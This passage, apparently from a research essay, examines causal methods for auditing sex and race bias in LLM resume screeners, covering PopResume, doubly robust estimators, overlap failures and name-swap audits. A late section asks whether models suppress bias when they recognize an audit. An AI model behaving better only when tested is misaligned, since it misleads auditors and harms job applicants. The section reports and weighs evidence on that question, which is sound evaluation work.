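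This matters because causal graphs assume modularity, meaning that one arrow can be changed without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves a hydroxide ion, which behaves differently, rather than water with one property changed. In the running example, calculating the business-necessity effect means giving women the careers they would have had as men, while assuming that a female-typical name still means what it means now. If shorter careers are part of what it means to be a woman in this labor market, that assumption may be false.

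They also argue that these patterns make sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but this isn't the same kind of wrong as rejecting women, because earlobes don't affect anyone's standing in society. A model that isolates sex from everything associated with it therefore leaves out the reason to worry about sex discrimination.

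One good answer to part of this argument is to define X narrowly as the sex recorded at birth. Careers come decades later, so it makes sense to ask how they depend on it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could accept that this effect exists and still deny that it captures what is wrong with discrimination. The answer works less well for race, because ancestry influences both a person's race and where they grow up.

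The other answer is that changing one person is different from changing a whole society. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that an individual Catholic can reject papal infallibility without changing what Catholicism is. Similarly, giving one more woman in the running example a long career would not change what it means to be a woman, since half of the women there already have long experience. A path-specific effect can be read as an average of such individual changes, each made while the rest of society stays the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would object that we study individuals to learn about the general pattern, and that this pattern would change. That objection is strong if the auditor wants to predict a world where men and women have equal careers, but weaker if she is describing how today's screener treats today's applicants.

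### Studying perceived race instead

Many researchers avoid the problem by studying how a decision-maker responds to perceived race, an approach D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011. The experimenter changes what the decision-maker believes about an applicant's race, for example by changing the name on a resume, and doesn't have to imagine how the applicant's life would have differed if they had been of another race.

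Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that this doesn't remove the difficulty, because perceiving someone's race also affects how people understand the other facts about them. For example, a prosecutor might read that a Black suspect and a white suspect were both arrested in Brownsville, a largely Black, low-income part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may find that location expected for the Black suspect and surprising for the white suspect, so matching the files on location creates another difference between the suspects.

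The same can happen with resumes. Webster describes a study in which Black graduates of elite universities received only as many callbacks as white graduates of much less selective universities. Employers apparently valued the same degree less when they believed the applicant was Black.

For a language model, the auditor can avoid the question of perception. The resume-to-score link is a relationship between a text and a number, so she doesn't need to know what the model infers from a name. If a name changes how the screener treats experience, the four scores in the running example (76, 70, 54 and 50) already include that effect, as a 2-point bonus for having both long experience and a male-typical name. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann dislike calling this an interaction, since the word suggests two separate meanings that later combine, but the choice of word doesn't change the scores.

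Perceived race would be a worse measure here. Tonneau and colleagues asked their models to identify the race of users with Black-coded names, and GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 9% to 36% of them, depending on the list of names. OLMo 2 responded to dialect without identifying anyone's race from it. An audit based on the models' answers about race would miss these effects.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right that the scores can't show what equal treatment requires. If long experience is harder for women to get, a woman who has it may be more determined than a man with the same experience. Someone could then argue that a fair screener should give women more credit for the same line on a resume. Giving equal scores to identical resumes also reflects a view about fairness, which the auditor has to defend.

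### Breaking race into components

A different response is to treat race as a bundle of components, such as name, neighborhood, dialect and skin color, and to study each one separately. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow made the best-known version of this proposal in 2016. It suits an auditor, who can't change anyone's race but can change the name or address on a resume.

If the auditor changes the name and address separately, she measures the effect of each rather than the effect of race, and she must decide which of them count as part of race. Kohler-Hausmann's view also implies that the components get their meaning from one another, so their separate effects may not add up to their combined effect. The auditor can check this on a fixed screener by changing several components together, but she can't do the same for the components that shape careers.

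A 2019 essay in Phenomenal World suggests that path-specific effects might in theory meet Kohler-Hausmann's challenge, since they count more than the direct effect of race as discrimination. But it also notes that the method still starts by switching race between white and Black at the top of the graph, which is the step she rejects.

### What the objection leaves intact

The objection applies to the applicant-to-resume link, where the auditor has to imagine what a woman's career would have been if she were a man. It mostly doesn't apply to the resume-to-score link, because that link compares texts. The distinction can matter even for a single number, since the 4.50-point proxy effect in the running example supports two claims and only one requires an imaginary applicant.

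| Claim | What it compares | Does the objection apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A male-typical name adds 6 points to a resume with long experience | Two texts | No |
| 95% of men and 5% of women have male-typical names | Two groups of applicants | No |
| Women's average score would rise by 4.50 points if their names followed the men's distribution | Two sets of resumes | No |
| Women would score 4.50 points more if they had the names they would have had as men | Each woman with an imagined male version of herself | Yes |

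An auditor who accepts the objection can still make the first three claims. The third claim is about an interventional effect, which can be non-zero even when no applicant would have scored differently as a member of the other sex. This drawback matters little to an auditor who thinks it makes no sense to compare an applicant with herself as a man. An auditor who wants to tell a particular woman what she lost by not being a man needs the fourth claim, and has to defend the idea of that woman as a man.

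## How has the split been estimated, and what did it find?

Yu and colleagues were, as far as they know, the first to estimate path-specific effects for LLM resume screeners. They built a dataset called PopResume, had language models score its resumes, and divided the gaps between groups into direct, business-necessity and proxy effects. Their estimates of the total gaps are probably sound. The split is much less reliable, mainly because it depends on how the models score men with women's names, and few such men exist.

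### The resumes

PopResume contains 60,884 synthetic resumes for five occupations: 17,632 for registered nurses, 16,188 for elementary and middle school teachers, 13,370 for software developers, 7,784 for accountants and auditors, and 5,910 for construction laborers. Yu and colleagues started from population statistics to preserve the link between a person's sex and qualifications, which many earlier audits broke by attaching names to existing or invented careers.

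- The US Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2023 supplies sex, race, age, education and state.
- Years of experience come from a model fitted to the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families. The model predicts an average for each profile and draws a value from a normal distribution around it, between zero and the person's age minus 18.
- First names come from Social Security records for people of the same sex and age.
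- Surnames come from 2010 census counts by race.

Fixed rules then turn each profile into text. For example, someone with less than three years of experience gets one past job, and someone with more than ten gets up to four. The rules pick school names, majors and job descriptions at random from lists that do not depend on sex or race.

Education and experience count as qualifications, and first name, surname and state count as proxies, though it is unclear whether state belongs with them. The dataset's documentation lists state as either a proxy or a confounder, lists region as a confounder, and includes only the three name categories among the proxies that the estimator uses. If the analysis adjusts for region and also groups states into regions, the published proxy effects come from names alone, because state adds no information beyond region.

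The researchers drew names separately, so names in PopResume are related to qualifications only through age, sex and race. The causal graph is therefore correct about names in this dataset, but the dataset can't be used to test whether names and careers share a hidden cause among real applicants. Education and state come from the same survey respondent, so any hidden cause they share, such as family wealth, also links them in the resumes.

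The documentation calls this pool of current workers "qualified by construction", so PopResume can't show how a screener treats unqualified applicants.

Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored the resumes as text. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored them in two image formats, with and without a photo of the applicant. Five occupations, three formats, two protected attributes and four models per format make 120 cases. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the results don't reliably show what a current screener would do.

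### Effects that do not depend on the order

Take women as x₀ and men as x₁. Let S(q, p) be the average score that men would get with qualifications from group q and proxies from group p, where m stands for men and f for women. S(m, m) is men's actual average, and S(f, f) is what men would average with women's qualifications and proxies. All of these averages adjust for age. The three effects are then

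Direct effect = S(f, f) − women's average

Business-necessity effect = ½[S(m, m) − S(f, m)] + ½[S(m, f) − S(f, f)]

Proxy effect = ½[S(m, m) − S(m, f)] + ½[S(f, m) − S(f, f)]

Yu and colleagues abbreviate the last two effects as BIE and RIE. Each is averaged over the two orders of change, which gives 4.20 and 4.68 points in the running example. The three effects always add up to the total.

For race, x₀ is everyone in the data who isn't white. This combines Black applicants with Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, so a penalty for one group could cancel an advantage for the other. The researchers dropped 632 American Indian and Alaska Native profiles to keep the estimates stable.

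With z standing for age and any other confounders, the formulas that identify the hypothetical averages are

S(m, f) = Σ E[Y | x₁, b, r, z] P(b | x₁, r, z) P(r | x₀, z) P(z)

S(f, m) = Σ E[Y | x₁, b, r, z] P(b | x₀, r, z) P(r | x₁, z) P(z)

S(f, f) = Σ E[Y | x₁, b, r, z] P(b, r | x₀, z) P(z)

As noted earlier, the first two formulas place proxies before qualifications, which suits first names better than states.

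Yu and colleagues adapt their proofs from *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2025). Zhang and colleagues study how much of the racial difference in ventilator use comes from pulse oximeters, which tend to overestimate blood oxygen in dark-skinned patients. The 2025 proofs require that no hidden factor influences both groups of mediators, so they would not hold for the resumes if family wealth affects both education and state.

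### Doubly robust estimation

One way to estimate S(m, f) is to predict men's scores from their names and average the predictions over women's names. Another is to give each man a weight, so that the weighted men have the same mix of names as women. A doubly robust estimator combines the two and converges to the right answer if either the predictions or the weights do. Leaving out age, its formula is

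S(m, f) = average over women of h(R) + average over men of w(R)[Y − h(R)]

where h(r) is the predicted score of a man with name r, and w(r) = P(r | x₀) / P(r | x₁) is how much more common that name is among women.

In the running example, men average 69.4 points with a male-typical name and 64 with another name. Since 5% of women have male-typical names, the correct answer is 0.05 × 69.4 + 0.95 × 64 = 64.27. Suppose the auditor's model wrongly predicts 66 for men with other names. The first term is then 66.17, or 1.9 points too high. Men with other names score 2 points below their predictions, make up 5% of men and have a weight of 0.95/0.05 = 19. The second term is therefore 0.05 × 19 × (−2) = −1.9, which removes the error. If the auditor had also wrongly used a weight of 17, the second term would be −1.7 and the final error 0.2.

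The remaining error is roughly the error in the predictions multiplied by the error in the weights. Researchers can therefore use flexible machine learning models even though they converge slowly. Zhang and colleagues show that if each error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the sample size, their product shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), the usual rate for the error of a simple average.

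The full estimator adds corrections for qualifications and confounders. For each person it computes

φ = π₃(Y − μ₃) + π₂(μ₃ − μ₂) + π₁(μ₂ − μ₁) + μ₁

μ₃ predicts the score from all the coded variables, μ₂ averages that prediction over qualifications, and μ₁ averages the result over proxies. Each π weights one group to resemble the other. The estimate is the average of φ over all the resumes.

*On semiparametric estimation of a path-specific effect* (2017) derives an estimator that tolerates several kinds of modeling mistake, and *Semiparametric Estimation for Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Causally Ordered Mediators* (2020) extends the approach to any number of mediators. The researcher still has to know the causal order of the mediators, because the tolerance for modeling mistakes does not extend to a wrong causal graph.

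Yu and colleagues split the data into five parts and made predictions for each part with models trained on the other four. This prevents a model from looking accurate only because it has memorized the resumes it is predicting. They repeated the estimation on 500 random resamples of the data to get 95% confidence intervals.

### Five patterns

They call an effect significant if its interval excludes zero, and use this test to sort the cases into patterns. A case can fit several patterns or none.

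| Pattern | Significant effects | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discrimination without explicit demographic information | Direct | 49 of 80 |
| Discrimination masked by cancellation | Direct and indirect, in opposite directions, but not the total | 6 of 120 |
| Disparities from legitimate qualifications | Business necessity only | 6 of 120 |
| Discrimination through proxies | Proxy only | 6 of 120 |
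| Mixed pathways | Business necessity and proxy | 53 of 120 |

The total effects are small on a scale of 0 to 100. Without photos, the total effect of sex ranges from 2.8 points in women's favor, for Gemini and construction laborers, to 2.4 points in men's favor, for Mistral and accountants. The largest total effect of race is 4.3 points against white accountants, also from Mistral. Calculating these figures doesn't require estimating how men would score with women's names, so they are the most reliable results in the study.

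The clearest result of the photo experiment was also a total effect. InternVL2's gap for construction laborers was 0.07 points without photos and 7.16 points in men's favor with them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the image generator used to make the photos could have unintentionally varied details such as hairstyle or glasses, so some of the increase may come from those details.

Photos affected the estimated direct effects less consistently. Yu and colleagues report a noticeable increase in 8 of 20 pairs. In their full results for sex, the direct effect grew in 12 of 20 pairs and shrank in the other 8. A photo should make a person's sex easier for the model to detect, so the eight decreases are a reason to doubt the direct effects estimated without photos.

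### Re-reading the direct effects

A screener that reads only text has no direct effect of sex, so the 49 estimated direct effects must come from uncoded text, estimation error or a wrong causal graph. We can list the relevant uncoded text in PopResume because fixed rules generated every line. Among people with the same coded attributes and age, only the exact first name (which also appears in the email address), the exact state and the exact degree can still depend on sex. The name and state are proxies and the degree is a qualification, so none of them belongs to a direct path.

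The results for accountants suggest that estimation error is a large part of the problem. Gemini's total effect is 1.08 points in men's favor, but its direct effect is 5.25. This implies that men with women's qualifications and names would score 5.25 points more than women, and about 4.2 points more than men with their own qualifications and names. Yet men's qualifications are estimated to raise their scores by 2.03 points, so for the effects to add up to the total, the proxy effect has to be −6.21, a large penalty for men's names.

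A screener could behave this way if the few men with female-typical names happened to have names it scores unusually highly. A simpler explanation is an error in these men's estimated scores. If the estimates are e points too high, S(f, f) and S(m, f) both rise by e. By the formulas above, the direct effect then rises by e and the proxy effect falls by e, while the business-necessity effect and the total don't change. A single error would therefore look like both direct discrimination in favor of men and proxy discrimination against them.

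Without photos, 8 of the 40 direct effects of sex are larger than 2 points in either direction. In all eight, the proxy effect has the opposite sign, and the two effects add up to between −1.2 and 1.4 points.

Adding the direct and proxy effects cancels an error of this kind. It also returns the influence of uncoded names and states to the proxy path. The table below shows the published estimates for text resumes combined in this way. Positive numbers favor men.

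| Occupation and model | Total | Business necessity | Direct, as published | Proxy, as published | Direct plus proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.08 | 2.03 | 5.25 | −6.21 | −0.96 |
| Accountants: Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 2.02 | 3.37 | −3.05 | 0.32 |
| Accountants: GPT-4o mini | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.22 | −2.63 | −0.41 |
| Accountants: Mistral 7B | 2.39 | −0.11 | 0.97 | 1.52 | 2.50 |
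| Software developers: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.66 | 2.71 | 0.47 | −2.53 | −2.06 |
| Software developers: Llama 3.1 8B | 1.19 | 2.76 | −0.11 | −1.46 | −1.57 |
| Software developers: GPT-4o mini | −0.03 | 1.63 | −0.88 | −0.78 | −1.66 |
| Software developers: Mistral 7B | −0.23 | 1.42 | −0.92 | −0.72 | −1.65 |

For accountants, Gemini's two large and opposite effects add up to a penalty for men of about 1 point. The sums for Llama and GPT-4o mini are both less than half a point. For software developers, the published direct effects differ in sign, but the sums are similar. All four models give men higher scores for their qualifications and subtract between 1.6 and 2.1 points through everything else.

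The sums are still approximate. They may include some effect of qualifications because, for example, the coding combines master's degrees with doctorates. The business-necessity effects also depend on rare combinations of attributes, and the re-reading uses those effects without adjustment.

The explanation does not fit race as well. Without photos, the only direct effects of race larger than 2 points are two from Mistral, and in both cases the proxy effect has the same sign. One possible cause is that the coding misses some details of surnames. It labels a surname as Black only if at least half of the people who have it are Black, so a surname with a 48% share could count as neutral.

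Direct effects can be more meaningful outside text-only screening. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) uses a similar estimator on real mortgage data from New York. It attributes 1.9 points of a 7.9-percentage-point racial gap in denials to a direct effect and 6.1 points to financial measures such as credit scores and debt relative to income. A lender may know an applicant's race from sources other than these measures, so a direct effect is possible.

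### Too few men with women's names

The estimates for men with women's names are fragile because of poor overlap. In the running example, only 5% of men have a name that isn't male-typical, compared with 95% of women, and those few men have to represent all of those women. In a sample of 1,000 men, these 50 men would carry 95% of the total weight, and the weighted average would be about as precise as an ordinary average of 55 men.

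In PopResume, the estimator also needs men with female-typical names. If half of the 7,784 accountants were men and 1% of those men had such names, the estimate of how men score with them would rest on about 39 resumes, spread over different ages, regions and levels of education.

When people's characteristics clearly separate two groups, weights become unstable and regression has to extrapolate to combinations of characteristics that are rare in the data, as Flachaire and Picard (2025) explain in *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions*. Doubly robust estimators combine the two methods, but this doesn't supply the missing data. Naimi, Jin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Residual-on-Residual Regression as a Tool for Effect Estimation in Observational Data* that the most popular of these estimators can be sensitive to even minor failures of overlap.

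The narrow published intervals don't rule out a large error. Gemini's direct effect for accountants has an interval from 4.76 to 5.71, but that interval comes from resampling, which measures only how much the estimate varies between samples. Suppose the model predicts scores 10 points too low for men with female-typical names, and the weights average 1.5 when they should average 1. The correction would then add 15 points instead of 10, making the estimate 5 points too high, and most resamples would repeat the error.

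In theory the weights average 1, but Zhang and colleagues found that in small samples they often didn't. To correct this, they divide the weights by their average, which they call self-normalization. The formula in Yu and colleagues' appendix does not include this step.

Grouping names into categories improves overlap. If the auditor coded exact names, many women's names would never occur among the men in her data. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that overlap becomes harder to achieve as the number of variables grows. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) describes the same difficulty in analyses that adjust for a whole text, where irrelevant words can produce a few enormous weights. Broad categories avoid this problem but introduce the spurious direct effects described earlier.

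An auditor can partly solve this problem if the screener reads only text. The formulas use only men's scores, but such a screener gives the same text the same average score whoever sent it. The auditor can therefore predict scores from men's and women's resumes together, using thousands of women's resumes to estimate how the screener responds to female-typical names.

Flachaire and Picard study a related method for wage gaps. Its standard of comparison at each set of characteristics gives more weight to whichever group is more common there, and the method avoids both extreme weights and extrapolation. They warn that including a characteristic that reveals group membership but shouldn't affect pay makes the unexplained gap look smaller. Names are such a characteristic, but the warning matters less for a path analysis, which reports the effect of names separately and doesn't treat it as a legitimate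 explanation.

### Significance and size

Yu and colleagues estimate five effects for each of 120 cases and report 600 ordinary 95% confidence intervals, with no correction for multiple comparisons. If every true effect were zero, about 30 of these intervals would still exclude zero by chance.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, does correct for multiple testing. Its main tests use the Holm procedure, which compares the smallest of k p-values with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false positive to at most 5%. Its exploratory tests use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

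Of the 80 direct effects estimated without photos, 49 were significant before correcting for multiple tests, and about 30 remain so after a Holm correction using p-values calculated from the published intervals. Chance alone therefore doesn't explain most of the 49, but the correction doesn't rule out a systematic error in the estimator.

The patterns also treat nonsignificant effects as zero. Llama's results for teachers count as a disparity from legitimate qualifications because the business-necessity effect of sex is 0.83 points and the proxy effect is not significant. But the interval for the proxy effect runs from −0.58 to 0.67, so names could matter almost as much as qualifications.

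Mistral's results for accountants are a more serious example. Men lead by 2.39 points, more than in any other case without photos, and the interval for the total effect is narrow, from 2.08 to 2.70. The business-necessity effect is close to zero and at most about 0.7 points, so most of the lead must come from something else. But the estimates of the direct and proxy effects are each too imprecise to be significant, so the case fits none of the five patterns. An employer who relied on the classification could miss one of the largest unexplained gaps in the study.

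Some statistically significant effects are too small to matter. InternVL2's results by race for construction laborers count as mixed pathways because of a proxy effect of 0.007 points and a business-necessity effect of 0.006. With thousands of resumes and a model whose scores hardly vary, even differences this small can be significant. An auditor would do better to decide in advance how large an effect must be to matter, such as half a point, and check whether the whole interval lies above or below that threshold.

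### Scoring the missing resumes

Yu and colleagues could have directly measured S(m, f), the models' scores for men's resumes with women's names, instead of estimating them. For each man, they could have kept his age and qualifications, drawn a first name from the records for women of the same age, rewritten the resume with that name and had the model score it.

This is the simulation method described earlier, and it removes the need for weights, predicted scores and name categories. It also makes the direct effect of a text-only screener exactly zero, since S(f, f) is then the average score of women's own resumes. It would require roughly one extra query per resume for each hypothetical average. The causal order of education and state would still be uncertain, and the profiles would still describe only people who already have the job.

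The estimator also needs testing on a screener whose bias is known. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked whether their method recovers the true effects, and they suggest building models with known biases that work through names or qualifications. Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of test on simulated patients. In one simulation the true effect was −0.163, and the ordinary and self-normalized versions of their estimator were both off by 0.006. In another, which imitated hospital records, the true effect was 0.001. The ordinary version had an error of 0.025 and a standard error of 0.176, even with 32,000 patients, while the self-normalized version had an error and a standard error of 0.004 each. Medical measurements separate racial groups much less sharply than first names separate men and women, so resumes would be a harder test.

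In a first version, an auditor could score the PopResume profiles with a formula instead of a language model. Like the one in the running example, the formula would use only experience and the coded category of the first name. She could then calculate the true effects exactly and compare them with the estimates. Because the formula doesn't use sex or any uncoded text, any estimated direct effect beyond sampling error would have to come from the estimator.

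## What do name audits of current models show about the proxy path?

A name-swap audit submits the same resume under different names and compares the outputs. It measures how the screener responds to a name when the qualifications stay fixed, which is one piece of the resume-to-score link. Multiplying the average response by how much names differ between the groups gives the name part of the proxy effect, which is 5 × 0.90 = 4.50 points in the running example.

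Most published audits report only the screener's response to names, and the names they use are usually more distinctive than real applicants' names. If 30% of Black applicants and 2% of white applicants had names like the Black-typical ones in an audit, and the screener treated all other names alike, a 5-point response would add only 5 × (0.30 − 0.02) = 1.4 points to the gap between the two groups.

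### Conflicting audits and a larger test

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier audits of language models. Two found that models favored women and minorities, four found the opposite, and two had mixed results. Lukk suspected that the question format partly explained the disagreement, and had 14 models judge requests for charitable aid in several formats. The models scored Black claimants 0.09 points higher than white claimants on a scale from 1 to 5 when rating requests one at a time, but ranked Asian claimants 0.067 places lower than white claimants when comparing requests side by side.

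*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the same reversal happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. The study sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each domain had 12 profiles, each shown under 40 names. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in groups of four. The study planned 36 comparisons, which covered Black, Hispanic and Asian names against white names, and women's names against men's, in every domain and format. None was significant after correction for multiple testing, and the reversal did not appear.

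Names may still have had an effect. In hiring, Black names got ratings 0.047 points higher than white names, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092, which would be significant at the usual 5% level. In lending, Black names got ratings 0.045 points higher. If these differences are real, they are small and favor Black applicants.

An equivalence test is more informative here because it checks whether the data exclude every effect larger than a margin chosen beforehand. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's two disparities as margins. For hiring ratings, the data exclude any difference between Black and white names above 0.084 points, which is about 2% of the range of the five-point scale. A response as large as the running example's 5 points out of 100 would therefore have been easy to detect.

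The first 150 groups of applications left too much uncertainty about the hiring rankings. The researchers disclose that they added 600 more after seeing that result. The combined data exclude a difference above 0.052 places, which is equivalent to one applicant in 19 moving by one place. The results for the lending and triage rankings are too imprecise to exclude a disparity of the size Lukk found.

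They also checked whether their analysis could find a disparity that they knew was there, by planting artificial ones in the triage rankings.

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably finds the two larger planted disparities, but the published effects in dispute are smaller than 0.10, so the equivalence tests matter more. Planting a disparity in the outputs also tests only the statistics, not whether the models detected what the names were meant to signal, which Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure.

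In one of their side experiments, the schedule that assigned names accidentally gave Black names to weaker applications. Under the original instructions, those applications averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the applications with white names. As a result, Black names appeared to lower ratings by 0.32 points when they reworded the instructions. Comparing the same applications reduced the effect to 0.01. An auditor therefore has to check that names are independent of qualifications in her test resumes.

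### Callback decisions across fourteen models

Gao and colleagues compared 24,024 Black-white pairs per model and found significant differences. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, advanced candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favored white names. Seven favored Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points. Two more favored Black names by about 0.4 points, but these differences were not significant after correction for multiple tests. The other four showed no clear difference.

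The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve other models favored women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that newer training methods first overcorrected the old bias and then moved closer to neutrality. They may be right, but only one of their models dates from 2023, so the comparison can't show whether the difference comes from the year or from that particular model.

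Qwen3.5-397B appears in both studies. In this one, it favored Black names by 1.04 points, a difference too large to be chance. Vohra and Ravikiran's five models, pooled, showed a shortlisting gap of 0.2 points in favor of white names, with an interval from 0.5 points in favor of white names to 0.2 points against them. The studies used different prompts and profiles, and pooling can hide one model's behavior. Vohra and Ravikiran's interval is also so narrow that names can have changed very few decisions. The models may have ignored the names, or few of the 12 profiles may have been close calls, as with the cut-off of 60 in the running example.

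An average gap can also be much smaller than the share of decisions that change. With Llama 3.1 8B, swapping the name changed the answer in 3,643 pairs (15%). The published gap of 3.01 points implies that about 2,180 of these changes favored the Black name and 1,460 the white name. Some of these answers would probably have changed on a rerun with the same name.

### Output formats and list position

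Before concluding that a screener ignores names, an auditor should check that its output responds to things that obviously matter. *Can AI Judge You?* removed three required qualifications from a resume for each of 14 jobs. The table counts the jobs in which the average output fell.

| Model | Score from 0 to 100 fell | Shortlisting rate fell |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 13 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
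| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

An auditor who found that names had no effect on Nemotron's shortlist decisions would learn very little, because those decisions barely change even when qualifications are missing.

Scores from the same model, Nemotron, do respond to names. *Can AI Judge You?* put 400 first names associated with five racial or ethnic groups and both sexes on two versions of each resume, one complete and one without the three qualifications. Nemotron produced 29 significant differences between groups, and the other three models produced none. For one orthopedic surgeon's resume, Nemotron's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. A separate test of Indian surnames found no significant caste differences in any of the four models. The paper's introduction summarizes these results as "little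 or no bias", which is fair for three of the models but not for Nemotron.

When a model compares several applicants, their order can matter as much as their names. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the first applicant in a list of four gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. Their largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations, although the data can't establish which effect is larger. The models in *Can AI Judge You?* favored later resumes, so an auditor can't assume which positions a model will favor. She can keep position from distorting the average effect of a name by balancing the order across groups.

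### Name effects and random variation

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, tested two newer models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, on resumes from 11 occupations. The models judged each resume on seven criteria, which a fixed formula combined into a score from 0 to 100. Average scores for other names differed from those for men's or white names by −0.07 to +0.32 points, and none of these differences was significant.

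Scores also varied between runs on identical resumes. Over seven runs, GPT-6 Luna's scores had a typical standard deviation of 4.1 points, and on average 30% of the five best candidates in a pool missed the top five in any given run. GPT-6.1 Sol's figures were 1.4 points and 18%. Adding a name to GPT-6 Luna's top candidates pushed 35% to 44% of them out of the top five, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary rerun.

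Ul Haq and colleagues ran the same test on JEV, a model that returns probabilities instead of text and hardly varies between runs. Women's names raised its scores by 0.16 points and Black names by 0.24, both significant. The two GPT models had larger estimates for women's names, at 0.23 and 0.26 points, but neither was significant. This difference in significance doesn't necessarily mean that JEV is more biased, because its effects are easier to detect.

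Noise can also look like bias. Morla and colleagues point out that if an auditor compares the spread between six groups' scores with the difference between two runs on the same resume, the spread will be larger even if names have no effect. Six random draws from a normal distribution span 2.53 standard deviations on average, while two span 1.13, so the ratio is 2.25 without any bias. In an earlier draft of their paper, they had found a ratio of about 2.4 and called it a substantial disparity. After the correction, the remaining effect in hiring was 0.16 to 0.31 standard deviations of the run-to-run noise, with white men's names scoring lowest.

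The same question arises when one model summarizes resumes and another judges the summaries. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) generated nearly a million summaries with four older models, using eight groups of names. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed how well the applicant suited the job. The factual sentences stayed largely stable across names, but the assessments occasionally changed a lot.

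When GPT-4o mini judged the original resumes, some racial groups scored consistently higher than others. When it saw only the assessments, that pattern disappeared, but changing the name moved an applicant across a cut-off of 6 out of 10 in 8.8% of comparisons, up from 5.6%. With complete summaries, the figure was 4.4%. Nghiem and colleagues also found that 72% to 88% of the cases with unusually large changes between names also had unusually large changes between reruns with the same name. Most of these large changes therefore reflect instability in how particular resumes are scored, which can be unfair to an applicant without adding to the average proxy effect.

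### Do models behave differently when they recognize an audit?

The small effects above could be misleading if models suppress their bias whenever they detect a test, and Lukk's results suggest this might happen. When several aid requests differed only in the claimants' names, the median model always split $10,000 equally. When the requests also described different situations, which disguised the test, the median model split the money equally in only 2% of the comparisons involving race. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

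Lukk offers three possible explanations: the models recognize an audit and behave well, they learned from similar tests in their training data, or they correctly treat identical claims equally. Part of the increase could also be noise, because the figures average the size of each model's gap regardless of direction. If every model's true gap were zero and each estimate had a standard error of $100, the average would still be about $80.

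Vohra and Ravikiran found that their models tied every set of applications, whether the applications differed only in racially typical names or only in a hobby or neighborhood. Equal treatment was therefore not specific to race. The models may still have recognized the test, since they described both kinds of set as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time when asked for the purpose in their own words. Either way, side-by-side comparisons of otherwise identical resumes are a poor way to measure a name effect.

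Recognition seems much rarer in less obvious tests. The models gave that description unprompted for 2% of disguised rankings and for none of the single applications. When the multiple-choice options included "a test of fairness or demographic bias", the models chose it for 70% of disguised rankings, but also for 74% of similar rankings with no demographic contrast, so the option itself evidently prompted the answer.

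These questions measure what a model reports about a request, and a model could react to a test without reporting it. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task (Gao, 2025)* found that making the testing context or the focus on gender more obvious in the prompt changes measured gender bias. An auditor can reduce this risk by submitting realistic resumes one at a time through the employer's normal system, mixed with other applications. The evidence so far gives little reason to think that test recognition explains the small effects in single-resume audits, but it doesn't rule that out.

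### How far a small name effect limits the proxy path

Suppose changing the name never shifts the average score by more than δ points at any level of qualification. Then giving an applicant the name they would have had in the other group changes their expected score by at most δ, so the name part of the proxy effect is at most δ in either direction. Like the earlier result for a response of exactly zero, this holds for any causal graph of the applicants.

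Audits usually bound the average response over their test resumes, which is weaker than bounding the response for each resume. Vohra and Ravikiran found that leaving out any one of their 12 profiles moved the main results by no more than 0.02 standard deviations. If the profiles are weighted equally, the effect for a single profile could still differ from the average by about 0.22 standard deviations, or 0.29 rating points, within that limit. An employer whose applicants mostly resembled that profile could see a larger effect than the average.

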